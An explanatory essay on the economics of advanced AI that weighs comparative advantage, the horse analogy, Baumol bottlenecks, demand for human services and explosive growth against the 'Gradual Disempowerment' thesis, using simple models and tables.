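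He treats AGI as a huge increase in the number of workers. In his general model, output depends on technology (A), labor (L), capital (K) and land (W):

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

The wage is labor's marginal product, a × output ÷ L. The table shows the results for a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, with a fixed amount of land.

| Change | Wage | Land that a day's wage can rent |
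|---|---|---|
| 100 times the workers | −84% | a hundredth |
| 100 times the workers and capital | −37% | a hundredth |
| The same, with technology twice as good | +26% | a hundredth |

The first row shows Barnett's short-run worry that AI workers may multiply faster than factories and railroads. In the second row, capital keeps up and only land holds wages back. Better technology can then more than offset the limited land, and Barnett thinks this could continue for many years, though not forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

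The last column suggests that his argument holds even if wages don't fall. In this model, technology raises wages and rents by the same proportion, so land becomes 100 times less affordable even when wages rise by 26%. Workers could still afford to eat if farmers learned to grow food on a hundredth of the land.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages tended toward subsistence but rarely stayed below it, because hunger reduced the number of workers, which made the survivors' labor more valuable. AI workers wouldn't starve if human wages fell below subsistence, so wages could fall as low as the cost of running the AI, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

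The economist Philip Trammell shows how much depends on the assumptions. If AI is a perfect substitute for people and land is scarce, wages fall. If land isn't scarce and people remain even slightly complementary to machines, wages can rise. One of his formulas, with its constants set to one, is:

output = (√capital + √labor)²

With one unit of labor, increasing capital from 1 to 100 raises the wage from 2 to 11 but lowers labor's share of income from 50% to 9%. Trammell also notes that natural resources receive only a small part of income today, so the pressure from scarce land is probably weak at first.

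But Trammell adds another way for wages to fall, which economists often overlook. Capital that helps workers, such as tools and trucks, could move to fully automated production because it earns more there. Workers would then have less equipment, and wages could fall even if no natural resource were scarce. Barnett replied that his own conditions were almost the same as Trammell's, but he considers them more likely to hold.

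Neither of them predicts poverty. People could live on investments, government payments or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse.

### What happened to horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage in some kinds of work. Their number in the US grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, during the age of railways, according to the economist Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026). After tractors and trucks arrived, the number of farm horses and mules fell to about 3 million by 1960. Most horses' work was no longer worth what it cost to keep them. Smith explains that feed had become cheaper, but urban land and the time of the people who looked after horses had become worth more in other uses.

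In *What About the Horses* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok replies that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses because they were better at every task by about the same factor. AI's advantage might vary by task, so that it is worth 1,000 human programmers but only two human economists. In that case, more AI makes each person more productive, because people's work frees AI for what it does best. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology, and they own the AI and can spend the proceeds on each other's services. He concedes that the prices of the goods people make could fall by more than people's productivity rises.

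Commenters on his essay doubted that horses and engines were so similar. Horses can find their own food, heal and reproduce, but most still lost their jobs. One commenter thought mass production mattered more, since producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while copying an AI takes perhaps 20 minutes. But *Learning (more) from horse employment history* acknowledges, in a comment from its author, that AGI could make living cheaper much more broadly than tractors did, which weakens the comparison with horses.

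Albrecht defines the horse outcome as one in which no dollar of spending passes through human hands anywhere in a supply chain. He considers this very unlikely, but his definition is stricter than what happened to horses. A large fall in demand was enough to displace them, even though millions were still on farms in 1960.

The comparison between workers and horses is weakest on income, because people can own things and vote, whereas horses depended on owners who stopped breeding them when they stopped being useful. That dependence makes the comparison fit gradual disempowerment better than a wage forecast, since Kulveit and colleagues worry about people whose welfare depends on others who no longer need them.

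### Jobs without bargaining power

In *Why I'm not worried about AI job loss* (February 2026), the writer David Oks argued that people keep a comparative advantage as long as adding a person to AI increases output. This describes complementarity rather than comparative advantage, since Ricardo's result would hold even if people and AI never worked together. As evidence, in a passage quoted in *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job*, Oks cited a rise in job postings for software engineers in the year after the coding tool Claude Code came out.

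A researcher who studies gradual disempowerment replied a day later in *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*. The researcher accepts that comparative advantage will keep some human work valuable, but argues that this doesn't determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay, how much bargaining power workers will have or who will own the AI.

In the example of the ten people and the server, people can lose bargaining power while keeping their jobs. If several owners compete for translations, the price of a plan falls toward one translation. A single owner who can refuse to trade may push the price toward four translations and keep nearly all of the gain. The people translate full time in both cases, so employment statistics would be the same.

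The reply also cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022, relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The reply's author admits that the evidence so far is inconclusive. If the pattern continued, senior workers would keep their comparative advantage, but fewer young people would get the experience to replace them. Smith has a similar concern about the speed of change. If AI took over medicine for ten years and people then regained a comparative advantage in it, the medical schools might be gone.

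### Is gradual disempowerment compatible with Ricardo?

The argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) is mostly compatible with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. It requires the economy to stop depending on people, which can happen while everyone has a job and gains from trade, as in the example with 1,000 servers.

Comparative advantage conflicts with Duvenaud's expectation that employers will also give new work to machines because people are less reliable and more trouble. While compute is scarce, an employer may prefer an unreliable person to an AI that could earn more elsewhere. Duvenaud would be right only if people cost more to supervise than they contribute, or if compute became very cheap. The disempowerment argument neglects this effect of scarcity. The omission matters most for timing, because scarce compute could keep human work valuable for years after AI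 becomes better at it.

Smith has moved closer to the gradual disempowerment view. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he wrote that the real economic danger is AI using up the land and energy people need, and that his argument amounts to a case for limiting data centers. That danger is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. Smith expects most governments to step in before people starve. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident, because they expect governments to depend less on people at the same time as the economy does.

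## Do bottleneck tasks keep human work valuable?

Comparative advantage can keep people employed even if AI can do every task. While AI still can't do some tasks, the Baumol effect may also keep human work valuable. When most tasks become cheap, spending shifts to the few that don't, and people may be the only ones able to do them.

### Shirts and haircuts

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) wanted to explain why cities were becoming so expensive to run. He divided the economy into activities whose productivity keeps growing, such as manufacturing, and activities whose productivity hardly grows, such as many services.

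Suppose 100 people each make ten shirts or give ten haircuts a day, and customers always buy equal numbers of both. Fifty people then do each job, and the economy produces 500 shirts and 500 haircuts a day. A new machine then lets each shirtmaker produce 100 shirts a day. To keep the numbers equal, about 91 people have to cut hair while nine make shirts, which yields roughly 900 of each. Shirtmaking productivity has risen tenfold, but total output only by about 80%. Even if shirts took no work, output could only double, because 100 barbers can't give more than 1,000 haircuts.

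Both jobs have to pay the same, or nobody would take the lower-paid one. A haircut therefore costs as much as ten shirts instead of one, and haircuts make up 91% of spending instead of half. Barbers are no more productive than before, but a day's pay now buys them ten times as many shirts.

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), Nordhaus tested these predictions on US industry data from 1948 to 2001. Prices rose faster in industries with slow productivity growth, as Baumol had expected. The shift toward these industries also slowed productivity growth in the whole economy. But the real output of these industries fell relative to that of others, so customers cut back somewhat on what had become expensive. Outside manufacturing, hours and employment tended to grow more slowly in industries with fast productivity growth.

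### When machines do nine tenths of the work

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), applied Baumol's idea to tasks instead of industries. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and the tasks are complements. Two forces then compete. Each newly automated task moves income from workers to the owners of machines, while each additional machine makes the automated tasks cheaper and moves income back to workers. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the result is:

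capital share ÷ labor share = [β ÷ (1 − β)]² ÷ machines per worker

Here β is the fraction of tasks that machines do. If people go from doing 10% of tasks to 5%, the number of machines per worker has to grow about 4.5-fold to keep the labor share unchanged.

The next table compares an economy in which people still do a tenth of the tasks with one in which machines can do all of them. As in Korinek and Suh's model, a worker and a machine are equally productive in any task both can do.

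| Machines per worker | Output per worker, people do 10% of tasks | Wage | Labor share | Output per worker, machines can do all tasks | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.2 | 11% | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 55 | 31 | 55% | 101 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 93 | 86 | 93% | 1,001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 98 | 99% | 10,001 | 1 | 0.01% |

With 10,000 machines per worker, people do a tenth of the tasks and receive 99% of the income. Most of the machines aren't needed, so their owners earn almost nothing from them. Once machines can also do the remaining tenth of the tasks, output rises a hundredfold, the wage falls from 98 to 1, and labor's share of income falls to almost zero.

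Aghion and colleagues also simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100% without reaching it, and workers still receive about two thirds of income in the long run. This outcome requires automation to be the only form of technical progress and not to outpace investment. If automation is too fast, the labor share goes to zero even though some tasks always remain for people. They acknowledge that economists don't know enough about how automation proceeds to say which force will be stronger.

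The same logic applies within a single job. In the talk slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so a tool that reads scans can make the rest of their work more valuable. Jones thinks that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise its pay, but expects Uber drivers to lose out because AI can take over all of their tasks.

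### What unlimited output is worth

Jones is also one of the authors of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, in which Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for the most extreme progress possible in part of the economy. Suppose some tasks account for a share *s* of all spending, and their output suddenly becomes unlimited. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is multiplied by:

1 ÷ (1 − s)

Similarly, if a flight takes half of a journey's total time and becomes instantaneous, the journey takes half as long, because getting to and from the airport is no quicker. For other elasticities, the formula is [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity between tasks. The table shows the factor by which total output is multiplied.

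| Share of spending on the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. These estimates cover only the tasks that software already does. Better software could also let machines take over other tasks, which may have a larger effect.

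For cognitive work, the formula probably gives too low a number because it keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, leaving out what displaced workers could produce elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work receives a third of GDP and other human work another third. If everyone displaced from cognitive work moved to other human tasks and did them equally well, total output would rise by 100% instead of 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by 48% instead of 19% with an elasticity of 0.3. The gain is still limited, as Baumol would have expected, but it is at least twice as large.

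### Is the elasticity really that low?

Jones and Tonetti support their value of 0.3 with estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor, most of which they put between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, since firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. Other economists have estimated higher values for capital and labor, including Autor and Kausik, who estimate 0.92. The table shows how much the elasticity between tasks matters. At an elasticity of one, unlimited output of any single task would make total output infinite.

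The income share of computers provides more direct evidence. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers accounted for about 3.0% of US business income in the latest data, down from 4.3% around 2000. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect if computing and other tasks are complements. But the share also depends on how many new tasks computers take over, so if a technology took over tasks much faster, its share could rise even with the same elasticity of substitution.

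### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much past growth came from automation by combining official data on US businesses from 1950 to 2023 with ChatGPT's estimates of when tasks were automated. They also study agriculture and four industries, including carmaking and computers. For each industry, ChatGPT listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could do in principle, such as assembling engines or attaching tires. It then estimated what percentage of each task was automated in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

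The Baumol effect explains why 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared if firms had automated nothing more after 1950. In the model, the faster improvement of machines, about 3.6 percentage points a year, counts only in proportion to the share of costs that goes to machines:

growth from machines = capital share × 3.6 points

With an average capital share of 35%, this comes to about 1.3 points a year. Without further automation, machines would have kept getting better at the same third of tasks. Those tasks would have become so cheap that the capital share fell to almost zero instead of rising to 42%, and further improvements would have added almost nothing.

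The 87% figure is sensitive to the assumptions. It drops to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% with an elasticity of 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen without new automation. ChatGPT's estimates of when tasks were automated matter even more. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines over people shrinks from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. Jones and Tonetti don't give a figure for the lost growth in that case. Their answer was still "around half" in a February 2026 talk, which Balsinde (2026) summarizes in *Past Automation and Future AI*, and they warn in the March draft that the numbers may change again.

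### Two simulations, three endings

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to simulate the future. In this simulation, automation speeds itself up because a richer economy spends more on research, which improves machines.

In the first simulation, machines keep improving as they have in US business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed at 2%. In the second simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes shortly before 2060, unless some tasks remain human forever. This simulation starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so it is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast.

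For the labor share, the speed matters less than what happens to the last few tasks:

| Tasks left for people in the long run | Labor share | Growth in the first simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | approaches 100% | falls to 0.5% a year |
| Ever fewer, but never none | about 64% | rises slowly toward 19% a year |
| None | falls to zero | explodes |

The first row has the highest labor share and the slowest growth. People eventually receive all the income, but the economy can then grow only as fast as people get better at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the first simulation, growth is almost the same in all three cases for about 75 years. Growth could therefore look ordinary for decades whether workers end up with all of the income or none of it.

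### Objections to the pace

The blog Bayesian Investor, whose author heard Jones speak in 2026, accepts most of the reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The author argues that the elasticity "ceases to matter" once the remaining bottlenecks are no longer human labor, so the forecast depends on how soon machines can do general physical work. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep some tasks for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

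The argument is that about a decade ago, AI systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 can't show the effect. That is a good reason to doubt a constant rate of 2% a year. The 2030 date is much less certain, because it extrapolates from progress in software and research on robot dexterity to physical work in general.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to how the model treats innovation. In the model, new ideas improve machines by the same proportion in every task, whereas in practice companies would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where they could make more money. Trammell made a similar point about highly paid work. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment, because slow-growing human labor is the main drag on growth in the model. AI might also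 make research more productive, or help people with bottleneck tasks without replacing them. Nearly all of these changes would speed up growth, but Coey admits that proposing them is much easier than building a model that includes them.

Jones and Tonetti accept part of this criticism. They describe their two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture of both. In their model, too, growth can explode once the last bottlenecks are gone. In his talk, Jones added that a change that takes 30 years instead of five can still be very large. So the disagreement is mainly about when machines will take over the remaining tasks.

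Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) predicts that AI will cause major changes during the same decades in which its effect on total growth looks small. Coey (2025) explains that the Baumol effect slows measured growth because some products become so abundant that they hardly count in the total. People could have nearly free legal advice, software and films while GDP grew at its usual rate.

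### When the bottleneck is not labor

The Baumol effect directs income to whatever is scarce, which may not be human work. If the last tenth of tasks in the earlier table required land instead of workers, the same arithmetic would give landowners 99% of the income. Bayesian Investor expects most bottlenecks after 2030 to be something other than human work, with energy as the main example. People who own land or power stations would become rich, and people who own neither would face the high prices that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

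Legal permission can be a bottleneck too. Suppose AI systems design 1,000 promising drugs a year, but the law requires human experts to review each one, and they can review only 20. An approval might then be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The reviewers still earn an ordinary salary, because they aren't allowed to sell their approval. Most of the value goes to the companies whose drugs get through, or to the government if it charges for reviews. The reviewers and the public gain influence over which drugs reach the market. Trust could work similarly if courts, insurers or investors accepted only a person's word for certain things.

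In an economy that can't automate wiring, an electrician would have high pay but little individual influence, since another electrician could take the job. Together, though, electricians could stop the construction of every data center in the country. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage because employers can turn to AI. That is plausible for work AI can do, but employers don't have that option for a bottleneck task, and the threat of a strike becomes more serious as more machines depend on the task. Jones makes the related point, about AI risk, that damage to a single weak link can greatly harm the whole chain.

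As workers gain leverage from doing bottleneck tasks, investors also have more to gain from automating those tasks and replacing the workers. In the earlier table, automating the last tenth of tasks adds almost nothing to output when there are ten machines per worker. With 1,000 machines per worker, it raises output almost elevenfold, and with 10,000, about a hundredfold.

Companies can remove a labor bottleneck by inventing a machine. They can get around a legal one by lobbying to change the law, moving to another country or reducing the human role to a signature. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value a human oversight rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to circumvent it, and that countries that keep the rule may fall behind those that don't. They therefore regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps that would need international coordination to succeed. Still, a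 legal bottleneck has an advantage over a technical one because better AI doesn't remove it automatically; somebody has to decide to give it up, and voters can object.

### Delay or prevention?

"Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't mention the Baumol effect, although the initial rise in wages in its chart partly reflects the effect. In the paper's text, the labor share "gradually tends toward zero". With strong bottlenecks, the share could instead stay level or even rise for decades as machines take over more and more tasks, then fall quickly near the end of that process.

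This omission matters more for when people would lose influence than for whether they would. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will eventually be able to replace people in nearly all work, and once it can do the bottleneck tasks too, the Baumol effect no longer protects labor. Still, a late, sudden fall in wages and labor's share of income would be harder to respond to than a gradual one, because governments and workers would see high wages and a healthy labor share until shortly before people lost their leverage. But they would also have had decades of bargaining power to secure property, votes or legal rights, if they realized in time that it was temporary.

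The Baumol effect would prevent disempowerment altogether only if people kept some tasks permanently and the rest of the economy could not grow without those tasks. Jones and Tonetti build the second condition into their model by making every task essential to all production. If people permanently keep even 3% of tasks, that is enough to limit the growth of the rest of the economy. This assumption is reasonable for an economy that produces for households, since parents want a good kindergarten however cheap everything else becomes.

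The bottleneck argument is much less reasonable for AI-run firms that mostly buy chips, electricity and machines from one another. Bayesian Investor concedes that machines may never take over dementia care or professional sports, but points out that companies don't need either to expand. This resembles Restrepo's distinction between work that growth requires and work that people would merely miss. As such firms account for more of total spending, a shortage of kindergarten teachers holds back less of the economy. If households had the money, care work could stay human and well paid without giving people any influence over the rest of production.

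The Baumol effect is therefore more likely to delay disempowerment than to prevent it. The delay could last decades if physical work is as hard to automate as Jones and Tonetti expect, but perhaps only a few years if general-purpose robots arrive by 2030.

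## Would demand for human-made services sustain wages?

Some jobs might stay human even if machines could do them well. A robot may one day play the violin flawlessly, but many people would still rather hear a person. A good is human-intrinsic if customers value it partly because a person provides it. Like a legal bottleneck, this preference doesn't automatically disappear as machines improve. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell (2026) argues that demand for human-intrinsic goods probably won't keep the labor share high, after building a strong case that it could.

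### A mild taste for human service

Trammell imagines people who value only two things, machine-made goods (K) and human services (L):

well-being = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

This preference for human services is modest. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 to a person's well-being and human services at most 1, so people could live very well without any human services.

Each person can work only so many hours, which limits the supply of human services, so this example holds L at 1 while machines multiply. Prices follow marginal utility, the well-being that one more unit adds, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. The labor share is the fraction of all spending that goes to human services.

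| Machine-made goods (K) | Well-being from one more unit of them | Price of a unit of human service, in machine-made goods | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 810 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles but the value of each unit falls by more than 99%, so total spending on them collapses. People already have nearly all the well-being these goods can give them, so they will trade 810 units for one unit of human service. The labor share approaches 100% whenever there is a ceiling on how much machine-made goods can add to well-being. The labor share would stay constant if each doubling of these goods cut the value of a unit by half.

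Human services are also a luxury in this example. At the prices in the third row, a household with less than 38% of the average budget buys none. A household with half the average budget spends 20% of it on human services, an average household spends 52%, and a household with ten times the average budget spends 81%.

Trammell thinks standard growth models underrate this possibility because they lump all goods into one "output", which people can either consume or turn into new machines. There, labor keeps a high share of income only if it remains a bottleneck in making machines as well as consumer goods. But robots could build robots without human help while audiences still wanted human musicians. The models also usually assume that spending shares don't change with income, so a billionaire spends the same fraction on live music as a cleaner. In *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic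 Preferences*, Struck and Velic (2019) let demand shift toward more sophisticated goods as people get richer. Labor keeps a substantial share of income in their model, but this is because the high-quality capital needed to automate those goods stays scarce.

### Why the share could fall anyway

Human service isn't the only thing that could stay valuable once most goods are abundant. Trammell lists several competitors for people's money:

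- **Other scarce goods.** Minerals, natural beaches, historical artifacts and patented products may also stay scarce. Mining makes up 1.2% of US GDP, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1%. Wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%.
- **Contests.** Armies, lawyers and advertisers try to outdo their rivals, so each side may want more however much it already has. If the larger army almost always wins, military spending could take up an ever larger share of GDP.
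- **Wants without a limit.** Some people would use any amount of wealth to live longer or to do good. Trammell's example is a utilitarian who can turn capital into happy artificial minds. People like this save more than others, so they could eventually own most of the wealth and spend almost none of it on human labor.

Human services also take time to enjoy. Suppose an hour of human service is always worth 1, and an hour with machine-made goods is worth N × (1 − e^(−K)), where N is their quality. If N is 2 and K is 0.5, the hour with machine-made goods is worth 0.79, so people prefer human service. If K rises to 1, that hour is worth 1.26, and nobody would go to a concert by human musicians even if it were free. Trammell compares this to rich people who prefer a driverless Waymo and wouldn't take an Uber at any price.

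This switch is complete only because the formula assigns the tenth hour of human service the same value as the first. If the first hour were worth more, people would buy fewer hours but not stop entirely. The argument also fits concerts better than childcare, because childcare frees up parents' time rather than using it.

Trammell's argument about new goods is more general. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend all their additional income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. In the first formula, such inventions raise the ceiling on what machine-made goods can add to well-being. The next table starts from the row with a labor share of 52%.

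| Growth in machine-made goods | Labor share if the ceiling stays the same | Labor share if the ceiling rises equally fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 52% |
| 2-fold | 99% | 35% |
| 10-fold | about 100% | 10% |
| 100-fold | about 100% | 1% |

The result depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If machine-made goods grow tenfold, the ceiling has to rise about sevenfold to stop the labor share from increasing. Trammell expects AI to invent new goods fast enough for that, and points out that substitutes have reduced the market share of most products in limited supply. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, as competitors introduced new drinks. He concedes that human identity may be harder to replace than a soda brand, since people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers.

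### What people buy as they get richer

Hubmer (2023) found in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* that richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services. Growth by itself therefore raises the labor share, but cheaper machines lower it. In an earlier version of the paper, Hubmer (2018) shows that equipment prices, relative to those of consumer goods, fell by about 3% a year until the early 1980s and by about 6% a year afterwards. The two forces roughly canceled out in the first period, but in the second the labor share fell by 5.3 percentage points in 25 years. If AI makes capital cheaper or more useful at a still faster rate, rising incomes are unlikely to offset the effect on the labor share.

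Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas argues that performers are too narrow an example, because the "relational sector" also includes education, care, hospitality and therapy, which together employ nearly 50 million people in the US. Machines might take over a doctor's paperwork while patients still pay for a person to explain the diagnosis and offer support. Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

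Historical data give this view some support. Imas cites research that credits rising incomes, rather than changing prices, with over 75% of past shifts between sectors, such as from farming to services. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* estimates that the effect of incomes on demand explains 42% of the increase in high-skill workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016. For low-skill workers, it explains 210% of the increase, meaning that their relative wages would have fallen without this effect.

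However, labor-intensive services aren't necessarily human-intrinsic. Hospitals and schools employ nurses and teachers mostly because no machine can do their jobs yet, so we can't infer from the 50 million jobs how many would survive once machines could. Spending on things people clearly buy for the human element is much smaller. Entertainment of every kind made up 4.6% of US household spending in 2024, and personal care products and services 1.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025). Among households between the 71st and 80th percentiles of income, spending on entertainment fees and admissions rose from $694 in 2014 to $1,228 in 2024, a 77% increase before inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expenditures* (2025). The 2024 figure is still less than 2% of an average household's spending.

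In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell added that the rich have probably bought more human service than the poor since the Dark Ages. Societies have become hundreds of times richer since then, yet they spend almost nothing on performers. Imas replied that today's rich are a better guide than medieval ones because they have plenty of automated alternatives and still choose human service, though they can't choose goods that nobody has invented yet. Imas claims only that the labor share will remain substantial, not that it will stay at its current level.

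### What people pay for a human

Experiments on willingness to pay have so far found less demand for human work than surveys suggest. Imas and a coauthor did find a premium in an experiment with art prints. Making only one copy instead of many raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and an AI-generated print by 21%.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found no premium for human-made computer games. Participants designed games with an AI coding agent, and an AI working without human guidance made others. In the first of three studies, players would pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. Professional designers also did worse than the AI. Players offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling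 players that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

People may also misjudge their own preferences. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the same story, written by GPT-4, and told only half of them that an AI had written it. That half rated the story lower than the other half did, but would pay almost exactly as much to read the ending. This was true even among the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing.

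Customers sometimes prefer to avoid people. In *Human or Robot?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analyzed 241,517 choices between human couriers and delivery robots at Alibaba's delivery stations. Customers were about 11% more likely to choose the robot when a package was privacy-sensitive, but slightly more likely to choose a person in bad weather.

None of these experiments tested Imas's best examples, such as care and therapy, where the customer has a relationship with the provider. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that personal ties might create a preference that a label doesn't. For care, the evidence comes mostly from surveys. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of them with current AI, and 58% if AI were better and cheaper than people. They considered another 12% morally off-limits however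 good AI became, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. It is unclear how much more they would pay to keep these jobs human. Imas says in Patel's podcast *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026) that economists lack the data to tell which jobs people would pay to keep human.

### High pay without leverage

Suppose Trammell is wrong, and the labor share rises to 99% as in the last row of the first table. If everyone then stopped working, the machines would produce as much as before, and well-being would drop by about 6%, from 10.6 to 10.0. If people instead earned 99% of income because they did the bottleneck tasks, the machines would stop when people stopped working. The labor share is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

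People with such high incomes would still have influence as buyers. They would spend only 1% of their money on machine-made goods, but if automated firms had no other revenue, those firms would have to make what people wanted. Buyers would have less influence if the firms mostly sold to one another, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Suppose households spend 100 on consumption, including 80 on human services, while owners invest 900 in new robots and data centers. Human services then make up 80% of consumption but only 8% of output. Workers would have little say over how the 900 is spent unless they were also owners.

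A high labor share could also be distributed very unequally. Trammell notes that it might stay high only because of a few top entertainers. If workers received 60% of national income and stars took nine tenths of that, all other workers together would earn 6% of national income. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, similarly expect that verified human work could command high prices yet provide a living for few people. Care could employ many more people than entertainment, but they warn that the women, migrants and lower-income workers who do much of it today might not receive the premium that customers pay.

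Some human-intrinsic jobs carry power, including two of Korinek and Suh's "nostalgic jobs", judge and lawmaker. Friis and Riley's respondents objected to AI administrative law judges almost as strongly as to AI therapists. If people insisted on keeping such jobs human, a few of them could preserve more human influence than millions of hospitality jobs. On a podcast with Patel, Trammell predicts that competition between societies would weaken this insistence. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar to happen to human oversight rules.

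## When would AI make growth explode?

How soon people could lose influence over the economy depends partly on how fast it grows. Duvenaud expects machines to outbid households for land and power only after the machine economy has doubled many times. Ten doublings take about 350 years at 2% growth a year, but only 26 years at 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call growth explosive when it reaches 30% a year. In some models, output becomes infinite within a finite time. The outcome depends mainly on whether AI replaces people in making goods, doing research, or both.

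### Why growth has been steady

US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future*. In standard models, growth stays steady because extra capital adds less and less to output and new ideas come from a slowly growing number of people.

Suppose an economy has a fixed workforce and this production function:

output = capital^(1/3) × labor^(2/3)

Each year, people invest a fifth of output, and 5% of the capital wears out. With one unit of labor and one of capital, output is 1. The investment of 0.2 exceeds the wear of 0.05, so capital grows by 15%. With 8 units of capital, output is 2, and the investment of 0.4 only replaces the 0.4 that wears out. Growth stops because workers already have so much equipment that more of it adds little output.

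Better technology can keep growth going, but somebody has to invent it. A common model of research is:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (technology)^β

Here λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, technology grows λ ÷ β times as fast as research effort. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite an estimate of about one third for this ratio in the US economy. If the workforce, including researchers, grows by 3% a year, technology improves by about 1% a year.

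Growth is steady now, but for most of history it sped up, because better technology fed more people, who had more ideas. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two millennia of population data. The curve implied that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The feedback weakened long before that date, because people had fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore it, since a richer economy can always build more machines.

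### When machines make the goods

If AI and robots can do all the work of making goods, output becomes proportional to capital. The table compares the economy above with one in which each machine produces goods worth half its own value every year. Both invest a fifth of their output.

| Capital | Output with a fixed workforce | Growth of capital | Output with machines alone | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
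| 1 | 1 | 15% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 4 | 5% |
| 64 | 4 | −4% | 32 | 5% |

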